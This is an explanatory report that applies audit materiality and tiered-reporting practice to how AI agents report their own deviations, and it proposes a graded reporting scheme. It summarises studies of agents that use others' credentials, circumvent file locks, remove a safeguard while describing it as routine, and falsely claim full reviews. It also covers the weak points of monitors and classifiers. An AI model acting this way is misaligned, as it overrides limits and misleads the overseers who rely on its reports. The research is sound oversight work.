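In a large group, subsidiaries or divisions may have their own audit teams, called component auditors, who report to the group auditor. The group auditor gives the opinion on the group's accounts. The AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material* explains that aggregation risk may be higher in a group because auditors may test each component separately. For example, five teams could each accept a small error without knowing about the other four errors.

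Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 600 (Revised September 2022)* (2025), the group auditor gives each component team two amounts. The first, component performance materiality, guides the team's testing and must be lower than the group's performance materiality. The second, the reporting threshold, determines which misstatements the team reports to the group auditor and cannot exceed the group's clearly trivial threshold. If the manufacturer had five subsidiaries, each would need a component performance materiality below £3.75 million and a reporting threshold of at most £250,000.

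Even with a £250,000 threshold, the group auditor might never learn of a £1.2 million problem. If each of the five subsidiaries had a £240,000 error with the same cause, no team would have to report its error on size alone. A group auditor who expects errors to recur across components has good reason to set a lower threshold. The same applies to a lead AI agent that receives reports from sub-agents.

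Component auditors must report misstatements above the threshold even if local management has corrected them. If three of a group's five subsidiaries correct the same wrong depreciation rate, the group auditor can check whether the other two use it. Component auditors must also report breaches of law, signs of management bias, control deficiencies, and fraud by the component's managers, whatever the amount. They may report some matters, such as suspected fraud or a new significant risk, before they finish their work.

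The standard lets the component amounts add up to more than group performance materiality. The Journal of Accountancy's 2008 article on group audits explains the reasoning, although it predates the current standard and uses overall materiality. Its example is a group with materiality of $5 million and five components of equal size. Giving each component $1 million would usually lead to too much testing, since it is unlikely that all five contain the largest permitted undetected error in the same direction. Giving each one nearly $5 million would be too lax. If each component audit had a 5% chance of missing a material error, and those chances were independent, the chance that at least one audit missed such an error would be:

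1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

For five components, the article suggests a combined limit of 2.5 times group materiality, or $12.5 million. A rough calculation gives a similar limit. If the components' errors are independent and of similar size, their combined standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24, times that of one component. The auditor could then allow each component $5 million divided by 2.24, or about $2.2 million, for a total of $11.2 million. Both limits assume independent errors. If a shared cause produced a $2.5 million error in each component, the total error would be $12.5 million.

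These larger allowances apply only to planning. At the end of the audit, the group auditor still compares the combined known and projected errors with $5 million.

Dividing the limit in proportion to revenue can give small components very low amounts. The article also describes dividing it in proportion to the square root of revenue. In an example with $2.5 million to divide, a component with a tenth of the group's revenue would receive $250,000 by the first method and about $360,000 by the second. The IAASB decided against putting worked examples in the revised international standard, partly because auditors might think it was endorsing a particular method.

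Information sometimes has to go down to a subsidiary as well. Suppose the group auditor learns that the parent plans to close a factory that a subsidiary depends on, but the subsidiary's managers don't know. If the subsidiary needs its own audit opinion, the group auditor must ask the parent's management to tell the subsidiary's managers. If the parent's management refuses, the group auditor takes the matter to those charged with governance of the group. If that also fails, the group auditor must consider advising the subsidiary's auditor to delay its report, subject to confidentiality rules.

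### Bypassing a recipient

The usual reporting routes depend on the recipient being honest and willing to act. If an auditor has reason to doubt either, they can take the report to someone else.

If the recipient may be implicated, the auditor can bypass that person from the start. The FRC's guidance says it may be inappropriate to report a significant deficiency directly to managers whose integrity or competence is in doubt. For instance, the auditor would first take concerns about expense claims to the audit committee, not to the finance director who submitted the forged receipt.

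A recipient who has only failed to act usually gets a chance to respond before the auditor reports to a higher level. Management can correct a misstatement before the auditor reports it to the audit committee as uncorrected. If the committee's oversight of financial reporting is ineffective, the PCAOB requires the auditor to tell the full board in writing.

Bypassing someone works only if there is someone else to tell. In a small company, the same people may own the business, manage it and oversee the audit. ISA 450 does not require the auditor to report uncorrected misstatements to the same person twice, but the auditor must make sure that anyone else with a governance role is adequately informed. If there is nobody else, the auditor's only options may be to qualify the opinion or resign. An AI agent that works for one person could also have nobody else to tell.

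The law sometimes forbids the auditor to tell management. Under money-laundering rules, an auditor may have to report a suspicion to the authorities without alerting the company, because a warning could harm the investigation. The ban can also cover the audit committee. ISA 450 says that these cases can be complex and that the auditor may want legal advice.

### Illegal acts under Section 10A

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets out a formal bypass procedure for auditors of companies that must file reports with the SEC. The section appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* and covers any act or omission that breaks a law or a regulation with the force of law.

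An auditor who learns of a possible illegal act, material or not, must determine whether it is likely to have happened. If so, the auditor must consider its effect on the accounts, including possible fines, penalties and damages. The auditor must then tell the appropriate managers and make sure the audit committee is adequately informed, unless the act is "clearly inconsequential". That exception would not cover the manufacturer's £50,000 bribe because of its possible consequences.

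The auditor must report directly to the board if three conditions all hold: the illegal act materially affects the accounts; senior management and the board have not ensured timely and appropriate remedial action; and that failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation. If the manufacturer were subject to the Act and its auditor reported the bribe to the board on a Monday, the deadlines would be as follows.

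| Step | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor reports its conclusions to the board | As soon as practicable | Monday |
| The board notifies the SEC and gives the auditor a copy of the notice | One business day after receiving the report | Tuesday |
| If no copy arrives, the auditor sends its report to the SEC or resigns | Report due one business day after the missed deadline | Wednesday |
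| An auditor who resigns must still send the report to the SEC | One business day after the company's failure to notify the SEC | Wednesday |

Resigning therefore doesn't free an auditor from having to inform the SEC. The U.S. Code protects audit firms from private lawsuits over what they say in these reports to the SEC, and lets the SEC fine firms that wilfully fail to send them. In 1997, the SEC issued rules to put the procedure into effect. Robert Herz, who chaired an AICPA committee on SEC regulations, said the rules made it very clear when auditors had to inform the board and the SEC (Journal of Accountancy, 1997).

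The deadlines are clear, but they start to run only if the auditor concludes that the company's response was not "timely and appropriate". A reluctant auditor could accept a weak response, such as a reprimand for the sales manager who paid the bribe, and the one-day deadlines would never apply.

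## How closely auditors keep to their thresholds

Auditors do not always keep to the thresholds they set. The most detailed evidence comes from the FRC's 2013 review, in which inspectors compared what audit teams told audit committees with what the audit files showed. The review covered 26 audits by the six largest UK firms, for financial years ending between March 2012 and March 2013. Twelve of the companies were in the FTSE 350, and most of the others were smaller listed companies or unlisted banks. For each firm, the FRC deliberately included at least one company that was making a loss or close to it, so the results may not hold for audits generally.

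### Errors the audit committee did not hear about

Auditors tell the audit committee the amount above which they will report uncorrected errors. In four of the 26 audits, the team used a higher threshold for recording errors than the one it had given the committee. In six, the team did not report every error above the agreed threshold. The FRC did not say whether these groups overlapped, so between six and ten audits had at least one of the two faults.

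Errors that an audit team leaves out because its recording threshold is too high are harder to detect afterwards than errors it records but doesn't report. If the manufacturer's auditor promised to report errors above £250,000 but the team listed only those above £400,000, an error of £300,000 would not be on the list for a reviewer to find. Comparing the list with the committee's papers would reveal an error that was listed but not reported.

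In two further audits, the draft statement for management to sign listed uncorrected errors that the team had not reported to the committee. In another, the committee received lower figures for overall materiality, performance materiality and the reporting threshold than the team used, so it would have thought the audit more precise than it was.

Audit teams did better at judging the errors they had listed. The FRC found that they generally followed their firms' guidance when deciding whether uncorrected errors were material, and that they explained their reasoning.

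### Errors that nobody asked management to correct

In 14 of the 26 audits, the team did not ask the audit committee to have the identified errors corrected, although ISA 450 requires this. Some teams told the committee the errors were not material, which implied that correction was unnecessary.

Two of the 14 audits were at a firm that asked teams, in its template, to identify the corrections needed to bring total errors below overall materiality. If the manufacturer had £5.5 million of errors, recording the missing £0.9 million bill would reduce the total to £4.6 million, and the template would require no further corrections. This uses overall materiality as an allowance for known errors, and leaves a margin of only £0.4 million for errors the audit had missed.

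*The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2022) examines corrections that auditors proposed in a large sample of US audits inspected by the PCAOB, and compares those that management recorded with those it "waived", or left unrecorded. Waived corrections were associated with material misstatements and with incentives to meet or beat earnings targets. In the following year, auditors of companies with waived corrections did more work, charged higher fees and proposed more adjustments.

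These associations suggest that an auditor should treat a company's refusal to correct a small error as information about the company, even if the error is harmless. They do not prove that waiving corrections causes later trouble, because a company with poor bookkeeping would probably have more errors of every kind, including material ones.

### Defaulting to the maximum

At three of the six firms, every audit in the 2013 review used the highest performance materiality the firm allowed. At a fourth, more than half did. The files generally did not explain the choice, and the FRC saw no evidence that these teams had exercised any judgement.

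Most of the firms set the maximum at 75% of overall materiality, but one allowed 90%, and between a quarter and a half of its audits in the sample used 90%. For the manufacturer, that would leave a margin of only £0.5 million. In the nine-area model with independent errors, the chance that the remaining errors add up to a material amount is about 6% at 90%, compared with 2.6% at 75%.

How often teams use the maximum percentage their firm allows is a poor measure of how strict the firm is. For overall materiality, teams at two firms always used the maximum and teams at three firms never did, but those three firms tended to have wider permitted ranges and generally ended up with higher materiality. At one of them, most audits used a percentage above anything allowed at the two firms where teams always used the maximum. For example, a team that automatically uses its firm's 5% maximum on the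 manufacturer's profit gets £5 million, while a team that carefully chooses 7% from a range of 3% to 10% gets £7 million.

Consulting experts did not always help either. One team set materiality above its firm's maximum after consulting the firm's technical experts. The audited company was in the firm's highest risk category, with a history of many errors and doubts about its survival, but the audit file contained no evidence that anyone had considered this.

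Some of the pressure came from the firms. Five of the six had changed their guidance in the previous two years in ways that could raise thresholds or reduce testing, including the two that at least doubled their default trivial percentage. One told its teams to start from the top of the range. Another more than tripled its maximum percentage for one benchmark, as part of a programme that seemed to the FRC to be mainly about efficiency. A team that used the maximum may have been doing what its firm expected.

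### What had improved by 2017

In its 2017 review of 32 audits at eight firms, the FRC concluded that the firms had dealt with most of its earlier criticisms. Their guidance put more emphasis on judgement, and audit teams were better at showing how risk had affected performance materiality. One firm still allowed performance materiality to be set at 90% of overall materiality, but not for listed companies, banks or insurers. The firm with the most aggressive approach in 2013 had become the most cautious of the Big Four, and it set materiality below 5% of profit in about half of its FTSE 350 audits that used a profit benchmark.

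At three firms, teams still did not adequately justify choosing the upper end of a range. Firms also continued to let teams set performance materiality or the reporting threshold above the guidance without consulting technical specialists.

The FRC published no new count of audits in which teams left out errors or failed to ask for corrections. The two reviews therefore show that firms improved their guidance, but not how much more reliably teams reported errors.

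The FRC's conversations with 36 audit committee chairs suggest that some committees examined the thresholds more closely than others. Twenty-five chairs were content with overall materiality, and four of these had checked it against competitors' audit reports. Six had not discussed or challenged the figure, which surprised the FRC, and two said the auditor had not shared it. The few others thought it was too high, and nobody thought it was too low. Only about one in six chairs had discussed materiality for components. One had asked for a lower figure at a component that worried the committee.

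Chairs were more interested in the errors themselves. The FRC found that committees used errors above the reporting threshold to understand the business better and to challenge management. One chair said the uncorrected errors showed that the auditor was challenging the company, and let the committee find out how and why each error had arisen. Investors who met the FRC also wanted to know more about corrected and uncorrected errors. These are only self-reports, but they support reporting errors too small to change the audit opinion.

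### Later inspections

Recent British inspections have found more serious problems in other areas of audit work. The FRC's *Audit Quality Review*, published in October 2025, covers the 2023/24 and 2024/25 inspection cycles at the twelve largest firms. It groups the key findings, which are serious enough to give an audit one of the two lowest grades, under 13 themes. None of the themes is about reporting misstatements or setting thresholds. More typically, auditors accepted management's assumptions too easily when testing whether assets had lost value.

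In the following cycle, inspectors looked at communications with audit committees in all 116 audits they reviewed. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) does not list these communications among the areas with the most significant findings. Failure to report errors is therefore probably less of a problem than it was in 2013, although an inspector might treat one omitted £300,000 error as a minor finding.

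An audit can also go wrong before an error reaches the list. In the 2025 publication, the FRC criticised auditors for failing to evaluate differences that their stock samples had revealed. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, which covers seven firms and draws on eight inspections from the 2022/23 cycle, reports that some teams recorded a sample as random when they had picked items haphazardly, which could make the projected error inaccurate. Other teams overestimated the evidence from other tests and sampled too few items.

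Those small samples resulted from what teams chose to enter into their firms' calculators, not from the formulas. When the FRC entered the same details into each firm's calculator, including a £31.5 million population and performance materiality of £1.2 million, the sample sizes were all between 71 and 79 items. Some teams also still used unexplained round numbers, such as individually testing every item above 50% of performance materiality.

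The American evidence is less reassuring but also less specific. In the PCAOB's *Staff Update and Preview of 2022 Inspection Observations* (2023), staff expected about 46% of the audits they reviewed to have at least one deficiency in a category that includes communications with audit committees. The rate had risen from the year before, partly because of deficiencies in those communications, but the category also covers matters such as poor documentation. An account of common PCAOB findings on JD Supra, a legal news service, includes failures to tell audit committees about corrected and uncorrected misstatements. Neither source gives a separate rate for unreported misstatements.

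### Keeping thresholds secret

One firm in the 2013 review generally did not tell audit committees what materiality it had set. It said it wanted to keep the figure from management so its testing would stay unpredictable.

The concern is reasonable, especially for performance materiality. If the manufacturer's finance director knew the auditor was testing to £3.75 million, they could hide a false £3 million balance in an account the auditor would probably skip. But the FRC held that auditors could report materiality and still keep their testing unpredictable, because they can decide how much detail to give. For example, the auditor could tell the committee the overall figure without revealing which warehouses it would visit.

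Keeping thresholds secret would achieve little now. For financial years starting on or after 1 October 2012, revised British rules require auditors to explain in their published reports how they applied materiality. The firm said it would change its practice when it adopted them. A finance director can estimate this year's materiality from last year's figure and 5% of this year's profit. Management also receives the list of misstatements, and the smallest entry on it gives a rough idea of the clearly trivial threshold.

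Keeping the threshold secret also makes the auditor harder to scrutinize. The four teams that used too high a threshold for recording errors had told the committee a lower figure, and inspectors could identify them only because of that.

### Staying just below a known line

A manager who knows a threshold can try to keep a misstatement just below it, for instance by inflating an estimate by £240,000 when the clearly trivial threshold is £250,000. The manager can also try to split a larger misstatement into smaller ones. If the manager leaves a £600,000 cost out of the accounts as three £200,000 invoices, each for a different department, the omissions could look like three trivial mistakes.

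The evidence for such conduct is mostly indirect. Levitt complained about percentage ceilings but did not measure the practice he described. Choudhary and colleagues found an association between waived corrections and earnings targets, which is consistent with managers using materiality to protect a profit figure. However, the auditors in their sample had already found the uncorrected errors, and managers may have made them innocently and only later seen a reason to leave them in.

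More direct evidence would be an unusual number of errors just below a threshold. Suppose an auditor recorded every error at the manufacturer for several years and found 12 between £200,000 and £250,000 but only three between £250,000 and £300,000. If an error were equally likely to fall in either band, 12 or more of the 15 would fall in the lower one less than 2% of the time. But small errors are usually more common than large ones. If 60% would naturally fall in the lower band, the chance rises to about 9%, and the evidence of manipulation is much weaker.

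Auditors could not run even this test on the running list, because it omits most errors below £250,000. A rough tally of trivial errors, kept to spot shared causes, would also show this pattern if it included the amounts. Auditors could also make the tactic riskier by testing a few small items at random and asking what caused each error they found.

### Which failures come from having tiers

Some of these failures would occur under any threshold, while others depend on having more than one.

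| Failure | Would it occur with a single threshold? | Effect of having several tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a higher threshold than the agreed one | Yes | There are more figures to keep consistent, and one team gave the committee three wrong ones |
| Leaving out errors above the threshold | Yes | A document for another recipient can expose the omission, as the draft statements did in two audits |
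| Not asking for immaterial errors to be corrected | Not in this form | A team can use the higher threshold as an excuse to neglect its duties under the lower one |
| Choosing the maximum without justification | Yes, wherever there is a permitted range | Each extra threshold is another figure that a team can set too high |
| Keeping errors just below a known line | Yes | Avoiding the top tier gains less, because the error still goes on the list, but the lowest line remains exposed |

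Of the reporting failures that the FRC counted, the failure to ask for corrections was the most common and is the one most clearly due to tiers. A single threshold at overall materiality would not have served those audit committees better, because auditors would have had no duty to report the smaller errors at all. Setting it at the clearly trivial level would have removed the excuse for not asking, but auditors would have reported a £260,000 bookkeeping slip and a £6 million misstatement to the committee with the same urgency.

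## What AI agents report today

Most of the evidence on what AI agents report comes from coding agents, which write and run software for a developer. Their makers have put more effort into deciding which actions need permission than into deciding what the developer should be told afterwards. Developers still learn what the agent did largely from its own account.

### Permission prompts

A permission prompt is the simplest form of a single escalation threshold. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, so they seem to think harder about one decision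 on a whole job than about a long series of small ones.

About 62% of users have also bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Anthropic tested how well people review permission prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier, a model that decides whether to allow an action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

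The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is strong evidence that frequent interruptions reduce attention.

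### Auto mode

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with the classifier. Anthropic began making it the default on several plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, although some configurations, including automated runs, still started with manual approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead without a check, because the developer can review and reverse them. Most other actions, including shell commands and anything that reaches outside the project, go to a classifier.

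The classifier has a fast filter that flags anything doubtful and a slower check that reconsiders what the filter flagged. The slower check cuts the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raises the share of dangerous actions allowed from 6.6% to 17% in a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

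When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the process. This is a simple form of accumulation, since blocks interrupt the user only when enough of them add up. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 blocks by mistake, so reaching the limit usually means something is wrong.

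However, the count gives every block the same weight, whether the agent tried to delete a production database or share a harmless file. It also leaves out everything the classifier allows, so if the housing charity's agent made sixty permitted errors of £15 each, the count would stay at zero.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

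### Published designs with three tiers

Several 2026 papers propose tiers for other kinds of work. In *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) sort a security agent's actions by type, severity, reversibility and the agent's confidence. In their example, an agent finds an email requesting a transfer of €184,000, apparently from someone impersonating a client. The agent rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71, so an analyst must countersign before the work continues.

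*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) applies a similar scheme to software in regulated industries, where a change can move into a higher tier if it involves personal data or has an irreversible effect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by consequence and requires the owner's approval only for those such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It describes how often to prompt the owner as an unresolved research question.

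*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment system that checks each request against eight conditions, including a list of approved recipients and daily, weekly and monthly spending limits. A payment that meets every condition goes through automatically, and any other goes to the user. Raising a spending limit requires a fingerprint or face scan.

| Design | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier | Cumulative total | Evidence |
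|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's auto mode | Reading files and editing inside the project | Classifier decides | User decides after repeated blocks | Number of blocks in a session | Tested and in wide use |
| Fatouros and colleagues | Reversible research and triage | Analyst countersigns | Named person approves and records a reason | None in the tier rules | Proposal with a test plan |
| *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* | Runs automatically with monitoring | Person approves deployment | Agent halts until a person approves its approach | None in the tier rules | Proposal |
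| *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* | Low-risk reading, with a log | Server checks the action | Owner approves again | None in the tier rules | Proposal |
| Wang | Payments within all limits | User reviews | User confirms by biometric scan | Daily, weekly and monthly spending | Working software with a plan for testing its safety |

Wang's design is the only one in the table that adds up amounts. With a daily limit of £500, the charity's agent could make 33 payments of £15, and the 34th would go to the finance manager. Spending by a sub-agent also counts against the budget of the agent above it, so agents in a team can't each spend the full limit. But the total covers all spending, correct or mistaken, so it can't show that one supplier has been overpaid slightly every week. Wang also acknowledges that a user who gets too many review requests could start approving them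 carelessly.

In all five designs, the middle tier is another kind of permission, whereas an auditor's middle tiers determine who hears about an error that has already happened. The closest equivalent for agents is in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It recommends matching oversight to an action's risk and reversibility, and lists batch review as one option. A digest would be one way to provide batch review, but the document offers general guidance, not a tested procedure.

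### Deviations in realistic coding sessions

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) measured how often coding agents exceed their instructions. They took 100 real sessions from a public collection, cut each one partway through, and continued it with another AI model playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's commands. They ran three scenarios with three models on every session, for a total of 900 tests.

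| Scenario | Behaviour counted | Cases per 100 sessions | Model with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's login fails and a colleague's is nearby | Using the colleague's login | 1–6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| The user only asks questions | Changing files anyway | 6–31 | Kimi K3 |
| A file the agent needs to edit is locked | Getting around the lock | 87–94 | GPT-5.6 Terra |

The rate for the colleague's login may be too low, because in some tests the agent never came across it. The locked-file result is ambiguous, because an agent could mistake the lock for a fault. Lim and Neo therefore repeated that scenario with a written rule against changing read-only files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped changing them completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions. A principal who explicitly forbids an action in advance can therefore stop some agents from taking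 it, but not all.

An AI judge also scored every test from 1 to 10 for how far the agent exceeded its instructions and whether it told the user. Fixing a typo in the same file and mentioning it scores 3. Restructuring a module scores 5 if the agent discloses it, and a similar change across several files scores 6 if the agent doesn't disclose it. Many small undisclosed changes can also score 6 together, similar to how auditors add up misstatements. A second scale measures the consequences, and disclosure doesn't affect that score because telling the user about a deleted database doesn't restore the data.

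The models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on the first scale, and about seven in ten tests scored 1, meaning the agent stayed within its instructions. But because the scale combines the deviation with its disclosure, these averages don't show how often agents deviated without disclosing it.

An agent can disclose an action and still mislead the user. In one case, GPT-5.6 Terra found that a file had a deliberate system lock, removed the lock, and described the step as a routine repair of permissions, so a user reading the log would not have realized that a safeguard had been removed. The agent then worked on for about sixty messages without mentioning the unlocking again or restoring the lock.

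Lim and Neo also had to decide what was clearly trivial. A person checked ten of the judge's decisions in the questions-only scenario and disagreed with three. In all three, the agent had changed only comments or documents, which the person did not count. Lim and Neo kept the judge's stricter rule because an unstated materiality threshold would have changed what they were measuring.

### False claims of finished work

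Agents also misreport how much of a job they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review and asked them to report what they had covered. A single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read, but in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file completely unread.

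Leaving files unread would matter less if the agents disclosed it, but in 80.4% of the incomplete runs they did not. They explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in 27.5%. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 59% of its incomplete runs and never just omitted the gap, while Grok-4.6 mostly left it unmentioned. An instruction to disclose gaps might reduce omissions, but it would do less to prevent false claims of a full review.

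The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted that their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users at least knew about the gaps.

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, so their rates don't apply to all agent work. Results from ordinary use are less extreme but still poor. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against records of what the agents had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69.3% overstated success, for example by saying that a fix worked when nothing in the record established it. When users challenged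 a claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 further user turns and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions and found that problems that made developers object became less common overall over time, while inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of those that remained. That share could grow even if inaccurate self-reports were themselves becoming rarer.

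Developers' own tests can give a more favourable picture. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), by the agency Digital Applied, summarises Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. It puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the file-review tests, Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs. The results are compatible because the tasks differ and the file-review figure covers only runs in which the agent had a gap to admit. But a principal can't assume that an agent that summarises code honestly will also be honest about skipped work.

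Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that misaligned actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses by the model). Anthropic also found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to knowingly make false claims when its operating instructions called for them.

Training may be part of the cause. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if graders reward reports that sound complete, a model learns to write them whether or not it has done the work. They did not test this, but they note that OpenAI had tried to correct an earlier model's false claims by rewarding honest admissions of failure, and that its later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

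### Reporting on one's own work

Unlike an auditor, an agent usually reports on its own work, so a mistaken belief, such as the one behind the merged supplier records, can carry over into its report.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading the independence of a check on an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three things: who controls the checker, how many technical components the checker shares with the agent, and how hard the evidence would be to falsify. The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade. For evidence, an agent's own narrative gets a 0. Logs that the agent's provider controls get a 1, because the agent can't alter them but the provider could. Records get a 3 if protected hardware produces them and none of the parties could have fabricated them.

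A record that nobody can falsify may still be incomplete, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the check finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out. For the charity's agent, "no problems found" would become something like "checked 900 of 1,200 invoices; did not open 300 scanned ones". If software produced these numbers from the log, the agent could not overstate them.

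### A separate monitor

The obvious remedy for the problem of self-description is to have a second system check the agent, as auto mode's classifier does before an action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When Anthropic also gave it the explanations and the results of commands, the classifier performed worse on real cases of overreach.

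Withholding information also makes some actions harder to check. If a user asks an agent to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. A monitor for the charity would have the same problem if it received the command to merge two suppliers but not the supplier records.

A monitor can also check the report after the work is done. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log of the agent's actions. On 419 real reports, it scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to accurate and inaccurate reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers only asked it to find unfaithful claims, so it helps to tell a monitor which kinds of error to look for. But a detector that starts from the agent's claims is poorly suited to finding deviations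 the agent never mentioned, and a monitor has to start from the log to find those.

Monitors that resemble the agent catch fewer of its unreported deviations than the same number of independent monitors would. Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt a model from reliability engineering in which systems that share components also share some blind spots. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of the charity agent's deviations fall into a blind spot of its underlying model, and that the agent misses 20% of the rest. It then fails to report 28% of its deviations (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20). If a monitor built on the same model has the same miss rates, the two together miss 13.6% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20²). Adding more such monitors cannot bring the figure below 10%.

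If a monitor also misses 28%, but independently of the agent, both would miss only 7.8% (0.28²). This estimate is optimistic, because monitors from different companies may still fail on the same hard cases. In the version Anthropic described, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a Claude model was checking other Claude models.

Teams of agents need checks at each handover. Smyth and colleagues found that requiring an agent to delegate to sub-agents led it to cover more files, but depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete misled the user. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 can pass on a sub-agent's claims without verifying them. When a sub-agent returns its results, auto mode checks the sub-agent's actions and adds a warning for the delegating agent if it finds a problem.

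Monitoring may also become harder as models improve. OpenAI uses significant computing power to monitor all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, but reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A principal can depend less on AI monitors by using evidence that neither the agent nor its developer produces. The charity's bank statement, for example, would list the £300 payment and the account that received it, whatever the agent had reported.

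## A graded reporting scheme for an AI agent, worked through

The scheme below draws on audit practice to sort an agent's deviations into more than two tiers. It is not an established standard, and its figures are invented.

Parts of this scheme appear in other designs. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes four levels of control that a bank might want over an agent. The agent acts freely when an act is reversible and the stakes are low, people check intermediate cases afterwards, a person approves anything above a threshold beforehand, and some acts are off limits. The paper leaves the thresholds for future work. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, combine approval thresholds with activity logs and illustrate them with an email agent, but do not test them. Auditing adds a way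 to set the thresholds relative to one another and to keep count of what falls between them.

### Three limits and five rules

Suppose the housing charity has a second agent, which buys its supplies. The finance manager is the agent's principal and sets three monthly amounts.

| Limit | Amount | Closest audit threshold | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall limit | £1,000 | Overall materiality | The loss at which the manager would reconsider using the agent |
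| Working limit | £600 | Performance materiality | Triggers approvals and interruptions, and leaves £400 for losses that nobody has found |
| Floor | £50 | Clearly trivial threshold | Keeps small deviations out of the digest |

The other two thresholds depend on the overall limit, which triggers nothing itself. The floor is 5% of the overall limit, the percentage auditors use most often.

The agent and the software around it then follow five rules.

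1. A deviation on a fixed list of kinds interrupts the manager at once, whatever the amount.
2. A proposed action needs the manager's approval first if its expected loss exceeds the working limit, or if it cannot be undone and may do serious harm.
3. A deviation below the floor goes into a log, which groups deviations by cause. When a group's total reaches the floor, the group joins the running list as one entry.
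4. Every other deviation goes on the running list and into a weekly digest.
5. When losses on the running list reach the working limit, the manager gets an interruption.

The charity's fixed list might include using another person's credentials, paying a supplier whose bank details have changed, sending personal data outside the charity, and switching off a safeguard. Rule 1 also covers proposed actions, so the £300 payment to a new bank account would have waited for the manager.

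Three conventions from auditing make the rules harder to evade. If there is any doubt about which tier a deviation belongs to, it goes in the higher one. A bargain on one order does not cancel a loss on another. If the charity recovers a loss, the amount comes off the total, but the entry stays on the list.

Because agents' accounts of their own work are unreliable, separate software should apply the rules wherever it can, using invoices and bank records.

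### One month of purchases

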